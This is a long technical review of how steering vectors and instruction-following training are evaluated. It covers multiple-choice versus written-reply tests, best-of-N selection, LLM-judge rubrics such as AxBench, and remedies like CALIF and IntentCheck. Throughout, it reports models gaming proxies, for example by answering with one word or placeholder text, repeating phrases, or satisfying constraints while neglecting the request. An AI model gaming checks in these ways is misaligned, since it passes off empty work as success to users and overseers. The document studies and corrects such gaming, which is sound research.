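The meaning sometimes has a larger effect than the letter. It did for Qwen2.5-7B in the test with shuffled rows and new identifiers, and again under all five reassignments on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other three models, and on average, the letter had the larger effect on MNLI. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions "bad", "ok" or "good", the meaning had the larger average effect under all five reassignments. That experiment used different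 layers and a different strength, so the dataset may not explain the difference.

Building the vector differently can also help. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six letterings, the balance shifted from the letter towards meaning in all four models, and only Mistral still followed the letter slightly more. Under the original lettering, the averaged vector scored 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the ordinary one. But when the answer was a word such as "expected" instead of a letter, the averaged vector scored higher, at 3.91 against 2.85. A developer who compared the two on the original test would have rejected the vector with more control over meaning.

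An answer word can mislead in the same way as a letter. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every question about whether a conclusion follows. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Applying a steering vector only to the types of question it got wrong raised its accuracy on the benchmark to 100%. But when they applied the same vector to question types the model already handled well, where "entailment" was correct, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions. On three other benchmarks, adding a fixed bonus to the target label's score gave the same accuracy as the vector. The steering had changed which word the model produced without improving its reasoning.

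### From letters to written replies

A steering vector can pass a multiple-choice test and still fail to change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues rebuilt three vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2 Chat: hallucination (stating false things), refusal, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). They tested each on multiple-choice and open questions. Three language models rated each of the 918 written replies from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the median rating became the reply's score. People also scored 180 of the replies without knowing which were steered, and their scores correlated closely with the medians (0.93).

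Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, steering raised hallucination by 1.60 points and sycophancy by 1.11. Refusal changed by −0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The multiple-choice test had given a different ranking:

| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice (log-probability) | Written replies (0–10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (unclear) |
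| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (unclear) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (unclear) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (unclear) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (unclear) | +1.74 |

"Unclear" means that the confidence interval includes zero. The two columns use different units and steering strengths, so only the directions are comparable. Only one of the six cases, hallucination in the 13B model, shows a clear increase on both tests. For refusal, steering appeared strong in multiple choice, but the written replies showed no increase. For sycophancy, the vector appeared to have no effect or to reduce sycophancy in multiple choice, but the 7B model's written replies became clearly more sycophantic.

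The answer letters don't explain the discrepancy for hallucination and refusal. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the multiple-choice effects for both behaviours stayed between 94% and 110% of their original size. The vectors did make the model favour the intended answers, but only when the prompt listed them. Part of the refusal result may have a simpler explanation. One of the three judges, GPT-5.1, recorded no change, possibly because the unsteered replies were already at one end of the scale.

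A later experiment by Raj on four newer and older models had similarly mixed results. Raj took the steering settings from multiple-choice tests and had a language model rate written replies from 0 to 4. Average sycophancy was 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but didn't rise when steered up (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steered up or down. Nobody checked these ratings against human ones, and each behaviour had only 24 prompts. Still, both experiments found that sycophancy vectors worked in written replies and that steering towards refusal did not.

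#### The criteria of 2024

Pres and colleagues had already described the problem in 2024, with the example of a model that authorised a change when it saw the options and declined when it didn't. They proposed that an evaluation of steering should have four properties:

1. It tests the model in open-ended generation, in contexts close to the intended use.
2. It considers how probable the model finds a text, since a single sampled reply hides the alternatives.
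3. It allows comparison between different behaviours.
4. It includes a baseline, so that existing habits don't count as effects.

Pres and colleagues applied these criteria to contrastive activation addition, the method of averaging over pairs that Panickssery and colleagues introduced. For each open question, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. Pres and colleagues then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each continuation in Llama 2 7B Chat. They looked most closely at the quarter of the texts where the unsteered model was furthest from the wanted preference.

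Steering towards corrigibility lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of opposing texts by 0.04, but also lowered that of corrigible texts by 0.01. Steering towards short-sighted choices lowered it by 0.05 for opposing texts and 0.02 for short-sighted ones. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect on the log-likelihood of truthful or hallucinated texts. The paper concluded that the method was less effective than earlier reports had suggested, and that its success depended on the behaviour.

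The figures also suggest how multiple choice can overstate an effect. A score that compares only two options rises whenever the opposing option loses more probability than the wanted one, even if both lose some. The model then picks the wanted option more often when it must choose between the two. In open text, it can also write other things, and those have gained the probability that the two options lost.

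The test by Pres and colleagues only partly meets their own first criterion. The model assigned likelihoods to texts that GPT-4 had written, and these don't show what the model would have written itself. The 918 replies in the later study come closer to showing this.

### The case for multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests remain attractive for practical reasons. The model processes each question only once, without writing a reply, and the researcher reads the probability of each answer letter. The score has no sampling noise, so it can register shifts too small to show up in a few written replies. It also needs no judge, whose ratings would need checking. *Sweep Less, Steer More* calls the format a convenient testbed but notes that in real use steering has to hold across a whole reply.

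*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses multiple choice sensibly. It evaluates a new steering method mainly by having a language model judge written replies, then adds a multiple-choice test so that the conclusions don't depend only on a possibly biased judge. Each question pairs a true answer with a false one, and the results are averaged over three random assignments of the labels A and B. A vector that merely favours A would then help on about half of the questions and hurt on the other half. Researchers who use multiple choice should probably randomise the labels this way, since it takes little extra work.

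Randomising the answer letters doesn't make up for the lack of written text. The refusal vector in the study by Gao and colleagues still worked when A and B were swapped, yet it failed to increase refusals in writing. The multiple-choice score measured the model's choice between two given answers, without judge error. A researcher who uses such a score to learn what the model will write replaces judge error with a different error, which is harder to notice because the numbers look precise.

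The field seems divided on which test is standard. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation as mostly multiple choice, with open-ended text understudied. Three months later, *Don't Lose Focus* called written replies scored by a judge the standard setting. Anyone comparing steering results across papers therefore has to check which kind of score each one reports.

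Multiple choice may be most useful for quickly comparing many layers and strengths before testing a few of them on written replies. Even then, a developer can discard good candidates. On the figures above, one who kept only vectors with a positive multiple-choice score would have dropped the sycophancy vector, which worked on written replies.

Multiple-choice questions are of little use for measuring whether a model gives short working examples. A question with the options "(A) answer with code" and "(B) answer with an explanation" measures which description the model prefers, and the model's choice meets none of the four conditions for a reply. Using two complete replies as the options would come closer to measuring the behaviour. But the developer would have written the code in those replies, so the score couldn't show whether the model's own code works.

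## How a marker is gamed when a score depends on it

The misleading counts so far arose without anybody trying to raise them. In practice somebody usually is. A developer keeps the steering settings with the highest score, or trains a model to score higher, and then anything that raises the score without producing the behaviour becomes an advantage. This can happen in three ways:

- **Selection.** A developer tries many layers and strengths and keeps the combination that scores best. The model's parameters stay the same, so no learning takes place.
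- **Training.** A training program changes the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This is learning, and the model can pick up habits that no developer would have thought of trying.
- **Constraint over request.** A user asks a question and adds a constraint, such as "include exactly five numbers", and the model satisfies the constraint but neglects the question. The model learns nothing while it writes such a reply, though earlier training may have made these replies more common.

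None of the three requires an intention to cheat.

### Choosing the settings with the highest count

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steered three open models towards one programming language or library instead of another. They used five pairs, including Python/C++ and Matplotlib/Seaborn (two Python charting libraries). For each pair, they built a difference-of-averages vector at every layer. They added the vector at one layer at a time, counted the outputs that used the target, and kept the layer with the highest count. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the result. A language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled whether each output matched the target.

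The steering strongly affected which language or library the models used, but Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the labels do not fully measure whether the code is correct or good. In one test, they steered CodeGemma-7B between Matplotlib and Seaborn and raised the strength from 1 to 4.5. The share of outputs using the target library kept rising, but beyond a moderate strength the code became increasingly repetitive or incomplete. Choosing the strength by that share alone would have led a developer to a high setting that degraded the code.

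The study asked which language or library a model uses, and counting the outputs in the target language or library answers that, so the results weren't necessarily gamed. The same count would be a poor way to find the setting that produces the most working code.

### Luck and bias in the best score

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A steering setting's score can be split the same way. The setting with the highest score is probably high on all three, so its score tends to overstate its quality.

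Noise alone can raise the best setting's score considerably. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 settings for each behaviour, and compared them on 50 multiple-choice questions. If all 110 settings had a true success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 68% on average. On 50 new questions, the same setting would probably score around 50%.

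Like Raj, the study therefore reported its results on questions that had not been used to choose the settings. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) went further and repeated the whole procedure over five random splits of the questions. Its gains from reading the activations at a different place persisted, so lucky settings are unlikely to explain them.

Testing on new questions does not remove bias. A setting that scores well because it puts prose inside code fences will do the same on the test questions. The developer may then mistake a high test score for evidence that the setting produces working examples, when it shows only that the setting reliably produces fences.

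Some researchers exclude damaging settings before they compare scores. *LocUS* (2026) accepts a steering strength only if it meets two limits on validation data. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, may at most double. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, must stay at least 99% of the unsteered value. *Sweep Less, Steer More* required more than 28 of 32 written replies to be fluent. Such limits remove settings that produce gibberish, but a setting that puts fluent prose in a fence could pass all of them.

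A developer can also reduce the number of settings they compare by score. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranked the layers by how cleanly the two groups of training examples separate along the steering vector, which requires no steered replies. Steering only at the top-ranked layer took 5 runs instead of 110. For vectors averaged over whole replies, it recovered a median of 89% of the improvement that the full search found. Comparing fewer settings makes it less likely that one scores best by luck, but the ranking can still be biased. If every code answer in the training examples has a code fence and no explanation does, the groups may separate cleanly because of the fence.

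### When a harder search gives worse results

Selecting by score can lower true quality as well as overstate it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a case in which, past some point, selecting harder keeps raising the measured score while true quality falls. The simplest setting for studying this is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

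Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula for the average true quality of the reply that best-of-N keeps:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

Here u is a reply's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality of replies at that rank. The factor N·uᴺ⁻¹ is the weight that selection gives to each rank. With N = 1, all ranks count equally. As N grows, the weight shifts towards the top ranks, so the result depends increasingly on the true quality of the highest-scoring replies.

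Suppose the top 1% of replies by score are all broken, for example because a bug in the scoring program gives them high scores. A reply picked at random has a 1% chance of being broken, but the highest-scoring of 64 replies has a 47% chance, since that is the chance that at least one of the 64 comes from the top 1%. The average quality of all replies would barely reveal the problem.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in existing data. They examined 13 reward models, which are trained to predict how good a reply is, on five tasks whose answers a program can verify. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of replies were correct less often than the average reply. All six were on the code-writing task. With the worst of these reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random.

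So the failures were rare, and a developer who compares a few dozen steering settings is selecting among settings, not single replies. But the same arithmetic applies, a fence count is a much cruder score than a trained reward model, and code was the one task where selection backfired.

### Satisfying the constraint and neglecting the request

Each prompt in the IFBench benchmark combines an ordinary request with constraints that a program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built it with 58 kinds of constraint because models had overfitted to the 25 in IFEval (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). The program checks only the constraints, so a reply can get full marks without answering the request.

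In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate from 1 to 10 how well replies answered the request. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request on its own, it wrote a substantial explanation, which received an average rating of 9.33. When the reply also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker passed this reply, but its quality rating was 2.00.

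Among the frontier models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to write worse answers. All of them did well on the requests without the constraints, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. This matters to people choosing models because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures instruction following using only the IFBench constraint score.

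Some loss of quality may be unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary will almost certainly break that rule. But a model can easily write a good explanation with exactly five numbers in it, so the loss of quality in DeepSeek's reply was avoidable.

The marker for the coding behaviour can be gamed in a similar way. A developer might steer a model with the prompt "always include a code block". If a user then asks why Python sets lose the order of a list, the model could add a block containing only `items = []`. That would follow the instruction, and a count of code fences would record a success.

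### Training on the checker

In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model writes several replies to each prompt, the checker scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations this way, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. Each reply's score was the share of constraints it satisfied.

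On IFBench, the average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality rating, now given by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Anyone who looked only at the constraint score would have reported a large improvement in instruction following.

The model could have satisfied the constraints without this decline. One prompt asked it to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, it gave a clear explanation that satisfied the constraint and scored 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, its entire reply was the word "config", which also satisfied the constraint but scored 1. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points when the replies before and after training both passed the checker, and by 2.05 when only the reply after training passed. The checker gives a one-word reply the same reward as a full explanation,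 and a one-word reply is less likely to break a rule by accident.

Published models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that included constraint checking. All three satisfied more constraints afterwards but wrote worse answers. That stage also trained other skills, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

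Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the problem a year earlier. One of their trained models answered a maths question about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over. As a remedy, they added a reward model that rates the reply in general. A reply that satisfied constraints gained 1 point if its rating was above a threshold and lost 0.5 if it wasn't. This protected quality but gave up most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints:

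| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on the checker | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on the checker and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

### Rewarding a range of likelihood

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF, which needs no reward model or judge. It starts from a rule of probability. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a reply. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given both x and c is proportional to a product:

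p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is whether the reply satisfies the constraints, and the second is how likely the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. The checker measures only the first. The reply "config", for example, would be a very unlikely answer to someone who had only asked for an explanation of a function.

The second factor is easy to compute. The original model, frozen before training, takes the request without the constraints as input and assigns a probability to each token of the reply. The average of their logarithms is the reply's likelihood score. It is zero or negative, and a higher score means a more predictable reply.

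Rewarding a higher likelihood made the replies worse. On Qwen3-1.7B, this reward raised the average likelihood score from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after training on the checker alone (2.16). The replies became highly repetitive and more than tripled in length, from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Repetition raises the score because a language model assigns a high probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times. Each further copy adds probable tokens and raises the average, so without a ceiling the model can keep increasing its reward by repeating itself.

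CALIF therefore rewards a range. Before training begins, the original model writes two replies to each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Both get a likelihood score under the request alone. The score of the constrained reply becomes the floor, and that of the unconstrained reply becomes the ceiling. During training, a new reply's reward depends on where its own score falls:

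1. **Below the floor**, the reply gets only the checker's reward. It may answer the request less well than the original model did.
2. **Between floor and ceiling**, it gets the checker's reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint.
3. **Above the ceiling**, it gets nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

Take a prompt with a floor of −1.5 and a ceiling of −0.9, and three replies that satisfy all the constraints. One with a score of −5.0, perhaps a single odd word, earns 1. One with a score of −1.2 earns 1.1. One that repeats itself and reaches −0.6 earns 0. (If the floor happens to be above the ceiling, the bonus disappears and the ceiling still applies.)

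Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF gave a constraint score of 34.64 and a quality rating of 4.59. Quality was slightly above its starting point of 4.51, but the constraint score rose by less than half as much as under training on the checker alone. Both limits contribute to the result, as a test on Qwen3-1.7B shows:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 |
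| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Likelihood reward without limits | 36.78 | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 |

#### Likelihood as a new proxy

The likelihood score is itself a proxy, since it measures how much a reply resembles what the original model would have written. The repetitive replies show that a model can raise this score without answering better. CALIF limits the damage by making the bonus small and fixed, so a higher score within the range doesn't increase it.

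The range also reflects the original model's weaknesses. If that model usually answers a coding question with a wrong line such as `list(set(items))`, that line may fall inside the range and earn the bonus. An unusual but correct solution may fall below the floor. The ceiling could also penalize good replies, since a standard one-line answer might be more predictable than the longer reply that set the ceiling. Yoon and colleagues assume that the original model already answers requests well, which is doubtful for models that averaged 4.51 out of 10 on the constrained prompts.

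### A separate check of intent

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, attack the same problem by asking directly whether the reply did what the user wanted. Each reply goes through two checks:

1. Scripts test constraints such as length and format, and a language model tests the ones that a script can't, such as style.
2. A separate prompt, called IntentCheck, tells a language model to work out the purpose of the instruction and decide whether the reply fulfils it. The verdict is yes or no, and partial success counts as no.

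A reply earns the reward only if it passes both a scripted check and IntentCheck. For example, an instruction might require a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A script that looks for the brackets will accept the literal text "<<title>>", but IntentCheck should reject it because it isn't a title for anything.

To test whether this works, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions, which they call trip wires, with patterns for recognising typical shortcuts such as copied placeholders, empty list entries and pointless repetition. The results do not count towards the reward, so training cannot teach the model to avoid these patterns in particular.

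With IntentCheck, the share of trap instructions that triggered a shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. A version trained without IntentCheck took shortcuts much more often but scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.43% for the best version trained with it, so it would have looked like the better model on IFEval alone.

#### The verdict as a new proxy

IntentCheck makes shortcuts harder by requiring a reply to satisfy two proxies instead of one. A copied placeholder that passes the script will usually fail the question about purpose. But a language model's verdict is still only a proxy for the user's satisfaction, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that models can learn to score well with a particular judge without writing better replies. The trip wires detect only the shortcuts that somebody listed beforehand, so the true rate may be higher than 7.60%.

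Guo and colleagues removed maths, code and reasoning tasks from their training data because their checks could not reliably score them without reference answers. Their results therefore don't show that IntentCheck can tell a working code example from one that merely looks right.

### What a search for more code blocks would select

A developer might try many steering settings and keep the one with the most fenced replies. The fence rate is s·b + f·(1 − b), where b is the share of replies that show the behaviour, s the fence rate among those replies and f the fence rate among the rest. With b = 30%, s = 90% and f = 20%, as before, raising b by one point adds s − f = 0.7 points to the fence rate, and raising f by one point adds 1 − b, which is also 0.7. A setting can therefore raise its score equally by producing more working examples or by putting more fences around bad replies. Once f reaches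 50%, a point of b adds only 0.4, while a point of f still adds 0.7, so settings that add useless fences gain more.

A hypothetical search with 100 replies per setting might look like this:

| Setting | Replies with a fence | Replies meeting all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 41 | 30 |
| Layer 14, strength 1 | 62 | 52 |
| Layer 14, strength 2 | 71 | 58 |
| Layer 18, strength 4 | 97 | 22 |

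Selecting by fence count gives the last row, which is worse than no steering. The replies in that row might include explanations inside fences, functions that break off halfway, and the same line repeated in several blocks. If the score is the total number of blocks, a reply that repeats one correct line in five fences beats reply A five to one.

A stricter marker can still be gamed. If the developer requires valid Python, the search will favour any setting that often produces the valid but wrong line from reply D.

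The developer therefore needs to calculate the reported score on new questions and with a different measure from the one used for selection. New questions remove the advantage of settings that scored well by luck. A different measure, such as running the code, exposes settings that won because of a bias in the marker. The last setting in the table would score about 97% in a report that used new questions but still counted fences, and about 22% in a report based on the four conditions.

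One comparison by Yoon and colleagues shows how much the second separation can matter. They trained Tülu 3 8B with a bonus from a strong language-model judge, which used the same rating prompt as the final quality evaluation. The judge-trained model beat the CALIF model on that evaluation, the measure closest to its own reward, by 5.43 to 5.23, but CALIF did better on the other ten measures. The result was less clear for Qwen3-4B, where CALIF led on 7 of 11 measures.

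Using the better measure for the search too is preferable to counting fences, if the developer has the resources. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) comes close to this. It ranked layers on five measures, including whether the generated code ran and whether its assertions were correct, and chose the layer with the best average rank. However, a search over 110 settings with 50 questions each produces 5,500 replies, which is too many to read, though running the code in all of them may be feasible.

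A test that guides the search can also be gamed, since code can pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem. The developer then needs other evidence for the report, such as new test cases and a sample of replies read by hand. The fence count is still useful alongside these results. In the table, at least 11 of the unsteered replies have a fence or meet the conditions but not both. For the setting that the search selected, at least 75 do, and an increase that large suggests that the search raised the marker without producing the behaviour.

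## Ratings by a language-model judge

A language-model judge can check conditions that no fixed rule captures, such as whether the code in a reply addresses the user's question. It can also recognise the unfenced code in reply E without a parser. But the judge also makes errors, and a developer needs to know what they are before trusting a rise in its ratings.

### From prompt to number

A judge call is an ordinary request to a language model. A program inserts the user's question and the steered model's reply into a fixed prompt, which contains the rubric, the scale and the answer format, and then extracts a number from the judge's answer.

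*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses a typical judge prompt, which describes the behaviour, marks where the question and the reply begin and end, and asks for a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the behaviour is absent, 5 means the evidence for it is "weak or ambiguous", and 10 means it is unmistakable. The study counts a reply as steered if it scores 5 or more, so weak or ambiguous evidence is enough.

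The same prompt instructs the judge not to penalise replies that are incorrect or cut short. This suits a trait such as friendliness, because a wrong answer can still be friendly. If a rubric for working code included this instruction, a judge following it would not penalise the wrong order in reply D or a function that breaks off halfway.

Usually the developer prompts the judge to finish with a fixed phrase such as "Rating: 2", and the program searches the text for that phrase to read the score. Some calls will produce no usable score, so the developer should report how many ratings are missing. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), failed judge calls removed 4 of 300 replies from a validation study.

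The program can also read the probabilities that the judge assigned to the possible scores just before it wrote one. Weighting each score s by its probability p(s) gives an expected score:

expected score = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

If the probabilities of scores 0, 1 and 2 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the expected score is 1.5, but the judge will most often output 2. The expected score reflects that the decision was close. However, some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and a number such as 85 may span two tokens. If the judge explains its decision before giving the score, the probabilities also depend on that explanation, which might differ in a second run.

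### Single ratings, trait scores and comparisons

With single ratings, the judge sees one reply at a time. A short scale such as 0 to 2 lets the developer describe every score. A scale from 0 to 100 is less precise than it looks, because the rubric has to group the 101 levels instead of describing each one.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used such a scale in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave a model a system prompt that told it to hide a mistake, then steered it towards honesty. Their rubric divided the honesty scale into seven bands, including non-committal avoidance (45–59), partial disclosure (60–75) and full disclosure (90–100). The judge also received the facts that an honest reply would disclose, because it could not otherwise have recognised an omission. A separate call rated coherence from 0 to 100.

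The two best steering methods in that experiment averaged 77 and 75 for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, with uncertainties of 2.7 and 2.9 points. The scale is fine enough to record a two-point difference, but 112 test scenarios were too few to establish that one method was better.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Herbster and colleagues ran a tournament between five steering strengths and two unsteered baselines, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The strengths came out in the same order as they had in the single ratings, so uneven use of the 0–100 scale is less likely to explain that order. But the same judge gave the single ratings and made the comparisons, so a preference for longer replies, for example, could have affected both.

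The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of settings. Comparing every pair of seven settings once takes 21 comparisons per prompt, while rating each setting takes only seven ratings. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tried 625 combinations of settings on each test sample, which would have required 195,000 comparisons per sample. They instead recorded whether each output expressed the target concept or had become invalid.

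A comparison also gives only a ranking. When the judge compares C and D, one of them has to win, even though neither shows the specified behaviour. Comparisons are useful for choosing between two settings that both work well, but to find out how often a model gives short working examples, a developer needs a verdict on each reply.

### Three scores and a harmonic mean

Many studies of steering take their judge prompts from the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether a steering method can make a model include a given concept, such as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", while answering an unrelated request. For each of 500 concepts, the steered model answers 10 everyday requests at 14 steering strengths, with each answer limited to 128 tokens. The benchmark uses half of the requests to choose the strength and the other half to measure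 the result.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates every reply in three separate calls:

| Score | What the judge sees | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Concept and reply | Absent | Present, but minimal or awkward | Fully and naturally included |
| Instruction | Request and reply | Unrelated topic | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | Reply only | Highly unnatural, such as incomprehensible or repetitive text | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

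Evaluating one steering method at one layer takes 210,000 judge calls, which explains the choice of a cheap model. Each prompt includes an instruction to give a short explanation before the rating. In tests by Wu and colleagues, this worked much better than requesting the rating alone.

They also tried a single prompt that showed the judge the request, the concept and the reply together. The judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the request. The benchmark was built to detect missing concepts, but with this prompt it would have given a high score to an unsteered model's ordinary answer.

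The fluency score prevents a steered model from scoring well with fragments that relate to both the concept and the request but make no sense to a reader. Strong steering tends to make text incoherent. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that when they removed less of a vector's sideways component (the part that doesn't point towards the concept for that sample), both the concept and invalid output appeared at lower steering strengths.

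#### Working out the total

AxBench combines the scores for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F) with a harmonic mean:

total = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any score is 0

Scores of 2, 2 and 1, in any order, give a denominator of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the total is 3/2 = 1.5.

| Scores | Harmonic mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
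| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The plain mean is 1.33 both for a reply that is mediocre in two respects and for a reply that fails completely in one. The harmonic mean is 0 for a fluent, relevant reply that lacks the concept.

A reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Across two layers in each of two Gemma models, the difference-of-averages vector had a mean score of 0.239, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Since the lowest score above 0 is 1, at most 23.9% of the vector's replies scored above 0. The rest, at least three quarters, failed completely on at least one of the three criteria.

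That inference requires computing a total for each reply before averaging. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula this way. But the AxBench results in *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) match a calculation that averages each score over all replies and then takes one harmonic mean. For example, the average scores for prompting on Llama-3.2-3B are 0.63, 1.78 and 1.07, and their harmonic mean is 0.97, which is the reported total.

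The two calculations can differ greatly. Suppose one reply scores 2, 2 and 0 and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both totals are 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the scores first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower result, and here it gives a respectable score to a method that produced no acceptable reply. Anyone comparing AxBench totals from different papers should check which calculation each paper used.

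#### Limits of the combined score

The zero rule makes the total more sensitive to some judge errors than to others. When the other two scores are 2, changing the third from 0 to 1 raises the total by 1.5, while changing it from 1 to 2 raises it by 0.5. A judge that often confuses "absent" with "minimal" will therefore distort the results more than one that confuses "minimal" with "full".

Herbster and colleagues chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the baseline's coherence, instead of combining the two scores. This rule is easy to understand, but it applies to averages, which can hide broken replies. An average coherence of 87 could mean that nine replies in ten score 95 and the tenth scores 15.

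AxBench's instruction score also measures less than its name suggests. The judge is instructed to check only whether the reply is on the right topic and to disregard how informative it is. If the concept were "a short code example", reply D could get full marks on all three scores even if the judge made no mistakes.

In one example that Wu and colleagues print, a strongly steered model was asked to explain natural selection and wrote about sunshine, laughter and picnics. The caption calls the reply fluent but irrelevant, yet the ratings below it are 0 for the concept of enjoyable experiences, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The previous example has the same three ratings, so a copying error seems more likely than two gross errors by the judge. The judge's written explanation would show which happened, so there is good reason to save explanations along with the scores.

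### A rubric for short working examples

A first prompt for rating the coding behaviour might be: "Rate from 0 to 10 how well the reply answers with a short working code example." The judge then has to combine all four conditions into one number without instructions for weighing them. Reply F has a correct line of code after four paragraphs of explanation, so a judge could defend either a high or a low score.

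Four yes/no questions, each in its own call, leave less room for interpretation. For the question about removing duplicates, they could be:

1. Does the reply contain Python code? Consider the content and ignore the formatting. Code outside a code block counts, and prose inside a code block does not.
2. Does the code attempt what the user asked for? Ignore whether it succeeds.
3. Does the code produce each distinct element once, in order of first appearance? Assume that a list named `items` exists and that its elements can be dictionary keys. Work out the result for the list 3, 1, 3, 2 before you answer. Incomplete code counts as a failure.
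4. Does the reply have at most two sentences outside the code? Ignore comments inside the code.

A program then accepts the reply only if all four answers are yes. Letting the judge make this decision would bring back the problem Wu and colleagues had with a single prompt, where success on one criterion hid failure on another.

Reply C fails the first question because prose inside a code block doesn't count as a code example. If the question were only "Does the reply contain a code example?", a judge could accept the block because it looks like code. The wording about code outside a code block is there so that a judge doesn't reject reply E, which should pass along with A.

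The phrase "in order of first appearance" in the question separates D from A. Both lines remove duplicates, so a judge asked only about duplicates should accept both. D can also give the right result if the test list is already in ascending order, so the choice of list matters too. Even with a precise question and a suitable list, the judge is only predicting the result that a functional test would get by running the code.

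Reply F passes the first three questions and fails the fourth. A judge asked "Is the reply concise?" might also reject it, but would have to choose the limit itself and might choose a different one for the next reply. A fixed limit of two sentences removes that choice, and a simple program could count the sentences instead.

The third question has to change with every coding question, which takes work, as it did for Herbster and colleagues, whose judge needed the relevant facts for each scenario. A general question such as "Does the code work?" would leave the judge to decide each time which properties the result must have.

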